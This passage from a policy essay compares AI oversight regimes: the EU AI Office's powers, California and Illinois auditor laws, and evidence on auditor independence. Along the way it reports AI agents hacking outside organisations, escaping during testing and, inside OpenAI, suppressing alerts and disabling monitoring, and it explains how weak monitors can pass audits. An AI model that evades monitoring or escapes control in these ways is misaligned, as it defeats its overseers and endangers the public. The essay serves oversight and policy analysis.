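According to Ball, the voluntary programme soon became a licensing system in practice. By the end of June, the administration had ended public access to Fable, a new Anthropic model, because of security fears. It had also apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. Ball mainly complained that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. However, he accepts that the dangers are serious and that the government had to do something. His post carries a disclaimer that it is not an official or unofficial view of OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome.

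Without criteria, officials have good reason to refuse approval, because they will be blamed if a model they approve later causes harm but don't have to justify a refusal. They could also approve a friendly company's model and refuse a rival's, and outsiders would have no standard for judging either decision. HSE avoided these problems offshore by agreeing its procedure with the industry, whereas the Building Safety Regulator's late guidance drew complaints much like Ball's.

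Ball also doubted that good criteria would last, and thought a standard written in June might be irrelevant by September. This is a strong objection to a list of required safeguards. It has less force against a safety case regime, because the regulator could publish how it will judge an argument and its evidence, and let each developer choose controls that suit its newest model.

It is unclear who would be qualified to judge. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and a national security memo published the same week mentioned security officials but not CAISI. Ball writes that nobody he knows in the administration has experience of frontier AI. In the United States, the power to refuse a model therefore lay with officials who had little technical knowledge rather than with the government's technical staff.

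Hatheway criticised an early version of the plan in May, under which a review would not necessarily lead the government to block a model. She argued that reviewing a model "without consequence" was not meaningful oversight, and that reviewers from the intelligence agencies and the industry would not be independent. The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 a month later addressed her first objection but not her second.

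### What the AI Office can demand

The EU has written its powers into law. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties concerning "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, by Christoph (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes the office's powers, which are meant to escalate.

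| Power | What the AI Office can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Require technical documents, reports on models and other compliance records | To check whether a developer meets its duties |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test it directly or appoint independent experts, with access that can include source code | If the information is insufficient, or outside scientists raise a formal alert |
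| Order measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the developer breaks the rules |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A developer can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and close the matter, much as it settles competition cases.

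The AI Office still has less control over a model's release than HSE has over an offshore platform. A developer can put a model on the market without the AI Office first accepting its safety argument, and the AI Office can restrict the model only afterwards. A recall would not help if a model had already escaped during training.

The power to evaluate also suits some questions better than others. An official who can send prompts to a model can find out whether it will help with a cyberattack, but not whether OpenAI's monitor covers every research job or how long staff take to respond to an alert. To check those, she could demand the monitoring records under Article 91. She would also want to plant a harmless violation in a live run, but Christoph mentions no power to do so. The AI Office would probably need the developer's cooperation or a broad reading of its right to evaluate.

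The AI Office can also learn what happens inside a company from people who work in or with it. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool that lets people who work with developers report possible violations in confidence. An OpenAI engineer who thinks a monitor is failing could use the tool without OpenAI finding out. Reporting without OpenAI's knowledge is harder under the terms it gave Apollo.

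### How close a model report comes to a safety case

Developers can show that they meet the AI Act's duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Commission says it will trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information.

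The code's chapter on safety and security requires a model report for each of a signatory's most advanced models. The developer must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if it submits an interim report first. Much of the content would be familiar to an offshore assessor:

| Part of a safety case | In the model report? |
|---|---|
| Claim that the system is acceptably safe, with an argument | Yes: the developer must justify why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins |
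| Limits of the claim | Yes: the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold |
| Evidence | Yes: test results, and any reports by outside evaluators or a reason for having none |
| Controls | Yes: a description of the safeguards |
| Performance standard for each control | Not as a general requirement |
| Revision after important changes | Yes |
| Acceptance by a regulator before operation | No |

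The second row is valuable. If the Nimrod's safety case had been required to list the conditions under which its conclusions no longer held, someone might have had to include an increase in air-to-air refuelling. Similarly, an AI developer might have to state that its argument fails if the model learns to recognise tests.

The lack of performance standards is a weakness, as it was in the first offshore safety cases. A developer could write that it monitors the model for escape attempts without stating what share the monitor must catch, or how quickly.

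The report may also cover less than the developer does in practice. OpenAI (2026) says that its Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of its internal approach to specific legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. An assessor who reads only what the law requires may therefore miss controls that OpenAI relies on.

### The first requests for information

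The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm Prighter represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, probably the date the Commission made them public. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that more than thirty companies received a request.

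Most of the requests were about copyright and went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The others covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiry to OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which had hacked outside organisations.

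Each letter was labelled a "simple request for information" in its heading. Under the AI Act, companies can ignore a simple request about certain AI systems, but Mondaq describes requests to developers of general-purpose models as legally binding. Mätzler also found that the letters were less simple than their title suggested.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand summary of the Euronews story, adds that the AI Office wrote to the two companies because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. If so, voluntary disclosure fell short even though the incident was widely publicized and both companies knew the AI Office would soon be able to fine them.

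Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it, probably because the act regulates models on the EU market and a model in a test may not be on any market. A developer could argue that its released models comply and that its experiments are outside the AI Office's authority. If that argument held, the act would not cover testing, the stage at which both of OpenAI's breaches happened.

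### Are forty people enough?

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in March 2026, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and more than 140 in June. Its AI safety unit has about 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026) gives the unit's size as 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Fortune reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

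The six signatories Soares names, plus xAI and Meta, make eight large developers. Giving each a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, would take 48 people, more than the whole safety unit. The unit also has to read model reports, follow up complaints and prepare legal cases with the lawyers. It could probably investigate one or two serious incidents in depth, but it couldn't regularly check every developer's controls. The group Pour Demain, in a report cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, enough for 20 per developer.

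The European Commission expects to add about 40 more contract posts for enforcing the AI Act during 2027, according to its recruitment notice (2026). It is seeking technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The contracts are for "auxiliary tasks", a temporary category with fixed pay scales. By contrast, Hopkins and Wilkinson recommended secure careers and salaries that compete with industry for offshore inspectors.

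The AI Office can also call on outside scientists. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve for two years. They can raise the formal alert that allows an evaluation, and the AI Office can appoint some of them to carry it out. Christoph warns that few independent people are qualified to assess frontier models. Sixty advisers with other jobs also cannot replace permanent staff, as the Building Safety Regulator found when it had to borrow its engineers.

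The AI Office now also supervises AI systems that developers build on their own models, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. Staff who might have examined a monitor at OpenAI may have to deal with a chatbot on a social network instead.

The AI Office is also less protected from politics than its legal powers suggest. The Commission both decides whether to impose fines and negotiates with the United States over trade. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of consequences. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. SaferAI and other campaign groups urged the office to use its powers early, arguing that the first few months would set the tone for years.

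A regulator can open formal proceedings without immediately fining anyone. Under its law on online platforms, the Commission opened cases against X and others within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks that even these early steps made the platforms take the rules more seriously.

### Should the testers also be the enforcers?

Britain and the United States have kept testing separate from enforcement, partly because they had no AI law to enforce. This separation has advantages. Developers may give more access to testers who can't fine them, including access to a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Their engineers may also admit that they don't understand a test result, whereas with an enforcement body they might bring a lawyer and answer only the question asked. CAISI reached agreements with five major developers without a law, in less time than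 most parliaments would have needed to write one.

Researchers may also prefer inventing and publishing tests at an institute to preparing court evidence at an agency. If nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model will deceive its developer, the tests need to change quickly, but developers would have good reason to complain if an enforcer changed its tests every month.

The case against separation is that a developer can ignore the findings or end the arrangement. The Chemical Safety Board had no power over refineries, and California never adopted the safety case regime the board recommended. Offshore companies resolved nearly all the serious concerns that HSE raised about their first safety cases. They kept talking to HSE even though it could shut them down, which suggests that companies can be candid with a regulator that has enforcement powers. However, oil companies had to deal with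 HSE, while an AI developer can stop inviting AISI.

Having no enforcement powers did not protect CAISI from political interference. The White House removed its director and stopped its reports. A government would find it harder to silence a testing institute whose duties are set out in law.

Separation can also leave the enforcer without enough expertise. If Parliament created a British AI regulator without AISI's researchers, the regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts or borrow AISI's staff. The American officials who restricted models in June also lacked expertise, as did MMS when it approved BP's plan for a cement plug at Macondo.

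Britain could adopt a compromise modelled on the EU's Scientific Panel, whose members are not enforcement officials but can start an evaluation by issuing a formal alert. AISI would remain a research body, with a legal right to test models and inspect safeguards and a duty to refer serious dangers to a regulator. Parliament would have to define "serious" narrowly enough that engineers could still discuss ordinary faults with AISI. It could also bar the regulator from fining developers for weaknesses they had disclosed themselves, so that they would risk more by hiding a weak monitor than by admitting to it. The regulator could still order them to repair the weakness.

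## California and Illinois: private auditors under state law

Congress has not given any American body powers like those of the EU's AI Office, and some states have started to pass their own laws. California and Illinois both expect private auditors to do much of the checking, but only Illinois will require developers to hire one.

### SB 53 and the developer's own framework

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single event could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

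These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. As the California Legislature passed it, the act exempts reports on both from public records requests, so outsiders can read a framework but not the reports that might show it failing. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the EU's maximum fine.

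The state does not approve the framework, and no independent auditor has to check whether the developer follows it. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog claimed OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3 Codex model, and that OpenAI denied it. An auditor with access to the company could have told the public who was right.

### California's two laws on auditors

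Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, creates a class of licensed auditors called "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for choosing these auditors. Applicants must show that they are competent and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

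The California law does not require developers to hire a licensed auditor. The office of Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework in a California Senate press release. Auditors must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not on their findings. The agency could learn that an auditor had changed its test for deception, for example, without learning which models had failed the test.

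According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and stricter safety standards for auditors to apply. The final law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. Until standards are identified, each auditor uses its own.

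The other law, AB 1405, covers auditors' conduct. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must sign a statement that they followed the act's rules, avoid relationships that could impair their independence, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry.

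The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. The original bill barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or negotiating for one during the audit, but allows them to do so as soon as it ends.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the summer of 2026. It resembles SB 53 but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and assesses its internal controls for doing so. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the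 test as whether the developer has "substantially complied".

The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The act also sets rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Developers must run an anonymous reporting line for employees, send monthly updates to those who use it, and give directors a quarterly summary. If the auditor can read those summaries, she will know what concerns staff raised over the year, which could help her find problems.

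| Law | What the developer is measured against | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Its own published framework and the act's reporting duties | Large developers, without an auditor |
| SB 813 (California) | Metrics and methods proposed by the licensed auditor | Nobody |
| AB 1405 (California) | Its duties under California law | Auditors must register; developers need not hire one |
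| SB 315 (Illinois) | The act's requirements, including those for its framework | Large developers, every year from 2028 |

Under none of these laws does a developer have to submit a safety argument for an auditor to challenge.

### How a developer can pass with a weak monitor

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to plant 100 violations before each large training run and to have its head of safety review the results. The auditor confirms that staff planted all 100 and that the head of safety signed the report. The monitor caught 70, which suggests that it misses about three violations in ten. The auditor can mention this, but the developer has complied because it did everything it promised.

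The developer also chooses how much to promise. If it commits to catching 99% of violations, it breaks its framework by catching 98%, but an auditor will struggle to show that it broke a commitment to "appropriate monitoring". Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, and stricter audits strengthen that reason. A regulator reviewing a safety case could reject "appropriate monitoring" because nobody can test it.

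A compliance audit can still find serious problems. An audit of the Nimrod project team, for example, would have shown that it had not properly appointed the independent safety adviser its own plan required. Large companies also break their own rules, especially when a product is late.

Auditors may concentrate on what is easiest to check. Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, a phrase from financial auditing. Accountants have well-tested ways to establish that a committee met or a manager signed a form, but tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models are far less settled. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees a similar problem among developers. He says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo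 an assessment only because the law requires it.

### The attorney general sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could exploit. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he is suing for public nuisance and under a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened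 its safeguards.

A court order could make OpenAI's testing safer, and the threat of being sued may make other developers more careful. But Bonta filed this suit four months after the attack and has had trouble getting evidence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor with access to the monitoring system could have tested for that weakness before anyone was harmed.

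### California's November recommendations

Two days after the suit, Newsom released recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The agency recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all large developers instead of measuring them mainly against their own frameworks. Developers would also undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

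According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed auditors would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor who lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers.

The developer would bear the burden of proof. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who strongly supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that if a company could not show it met the standards, a court could require it to prove compliance before developing models further. This comes closer to the acceptance of a safety case than anything in the present laws. But the developer would still be proving that it met a standard, so much would depend on how good the standard was.

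State officials could also order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), most incident reports would be due within 48 hours rather than 15 days, and reports of imminent catastrophic risks would still be due within 24 hours. The attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days, so if the state had heard about it 48 hours after it began, a shutdown order could have stopped only the end of it.

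None of this is law. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that in late November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. By 2 December, lawmakers had not passed any legislation in response. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills. McNerney had proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

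Wiblin warns that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses, but they might have to weaken it to win those votes.

### The case for private auditors

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments set safety outcomes and license private bodies to check whether developers achieve them. Hadfield was later one of the four experts Newsom consulted. A similar plan is promoted by the nonprofit Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of that bill. As Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, describes both proposals in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, developers would choose whether to take part, and those that did would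 get partial protection from lawsuits. Auditors would compete for developers' business, which should encourage auditors to invent better tests.

Private auditors can pay salaries that a state agency can't, and they can change their tests without waiting for a new regulation. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also hopes they would keep technical findings separate from politics. The White House, which stopped CAISI's reports, would have had less control over a private auditor. But a state that can revoke auditors' licences can also pressure them, so they would be only partly protected from politics.

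Scholl's objection draws on the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. If an agency hesitated to give the top grade, the bank could go to a competitor. Many securities got grades that did not reflect their risk, even though the agencies had government approval, as licensed AI auditors would. Strict agencies lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ones came years later and were too small to threaten their survival.

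A weak safeguard is more likely to pass if the developer can choose its auditor. Suppose each of five licensed auditors has an 80% chance of objecting to the safeguard. It passes 20% of the time if the state picks one auditor at random, but 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) if the developer can try auditors until one approves. In practice, the developer would soon learn which auditor was most lenient and go there first.

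The incentives could be worse in AI. Many of the overrated securities failed within a few years, but a careless AI auditor might go decades without a catastrophe that exposed its mistakes. Scholl adds that some customers may prefer a developer with a lenient auditor because they expect that developer to spend more on features.

SB 813 avoids part of the problem because it gives developers no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive. A favourable audit is still useful in court, so developers have some reason to look for a lenient one.

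### What happened when Gujarat assigned auditors at random

The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. The plants chose and paid these auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues worked with the board to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

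The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size and followed them for two years. Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

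Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to take an accurate reading, so the new arrangement changed their incentive to report it. This is strong evidence for Scholl's worry about letting companies choose and pay their own auditors.

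The experiment can't show whether random assignment alone would have been enough, because the researchers introduced it together with central payment and repeat measurements. A second engineer can check the first engineer's reading by measuring the same chimney. A state could similarly repeat a test of how many planted violations an AI monitor catches, but it would be much harder to check an auditor's judgement that a model has no hidden aims.

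### Ways to make auditors less dependent

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Direct payment by the developer | The developer still decides whom to admit |
| Assignment by the state | The developer's choice of auditor | The auditor may lack the right skills |
| Rotation | The hope of keeping a client for years | The next auditor has to learn the systems again |
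| Liability | The low cost of a careless report | Damages may far exceed what the auditor owns |
| Limits on later employment | The hope of a job at the developer | Specialists may avoid auditing |

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. That would help auditors who depend on developers' fees, but it would not help METR much, because METR already refuses payment for independent assessments. The need for access also puts pressure on auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

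Both pressures would disappear if the state assigned auditors and the developer had to admit whichever one it sent. Scholl objects that random assignment would also end the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The second year in Gujarat suggests a compromise. The state could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests and give more work to auditors whose results matched its own. Auditors would then compete on accuracy. The state would have to draw from auditors qualified for the particular job, since a specialist in biological weapons may know little about monitoring systems.

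Rotation works badly when there are few auditors. If only two can assess a monitoring system, they will alternate, and each will know that it will audit the same developer again. Even with more auditors, each new team needs months to understand a developer's systems. A single long appointment that the developer can't end or renew would give the auditor less reason to please the developer and more time to learn its systems.

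Liability deters carelessness only up to the amount an auditor can pay. A firm with $10 million would lose all of it in a $50 million accident and could lose no more in a $1 billion one. Penalties can also be too small to deter. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. It would make more sense for officials to penalise false or reckless reports whether or not an accident follows, but somebody would have to repeat the auditors' work to find them.

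The 12-month employment ban that California dropped would have discouraged auditors from writing a lenient report in the hope of a job. It might also have discouraged some experts from becoming auditors, because the largest developers are the most obvious employers for their skills. California could have limited the ban to people who led an audit.

### What the state itself has to know

Licensing moves much of the technical work to private firms, but the state still needs its own experts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify their claims. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.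 They also list early decisions that will affect the state's approach for years, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

An official sorting incidents at the Office of Emergency Services has to recognise which of several dozen reports describes a new way for a model to escape. The Government Operations Agency has to judge the metrics and methods that auditors propose before it licenses them. An official with no experience of tests that use planted violations might be impressed by 300 of them, even if they are variations on only ten scenarios.

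A shutdown order requires the most expertise and leaves the least time to apply it. Officials would have to decide within hours whether the evidence was compelling and how a shutdown would affect hospitals or banks that used the model. They would probably have to rely on the developer and on an auditor who already knew its systems.

Checking the auditors would also require specialists. If an auditor wrongly passed one control in ten, officials who repeated 29 randomly chosen checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Assuming ten working days per check, this would take 290 working days, or nearly a year and a half of one specialist's time. Checking ten auditors this way would take about 15 specialists a year and cost roughly $3 million, assuming $200,000 per specialist.

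California could afford that. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an early version of the auditor registry alone. Finding the specialists would be harder. Wiblin says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth, and the state would be competing for them with the auditors and the developers. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.
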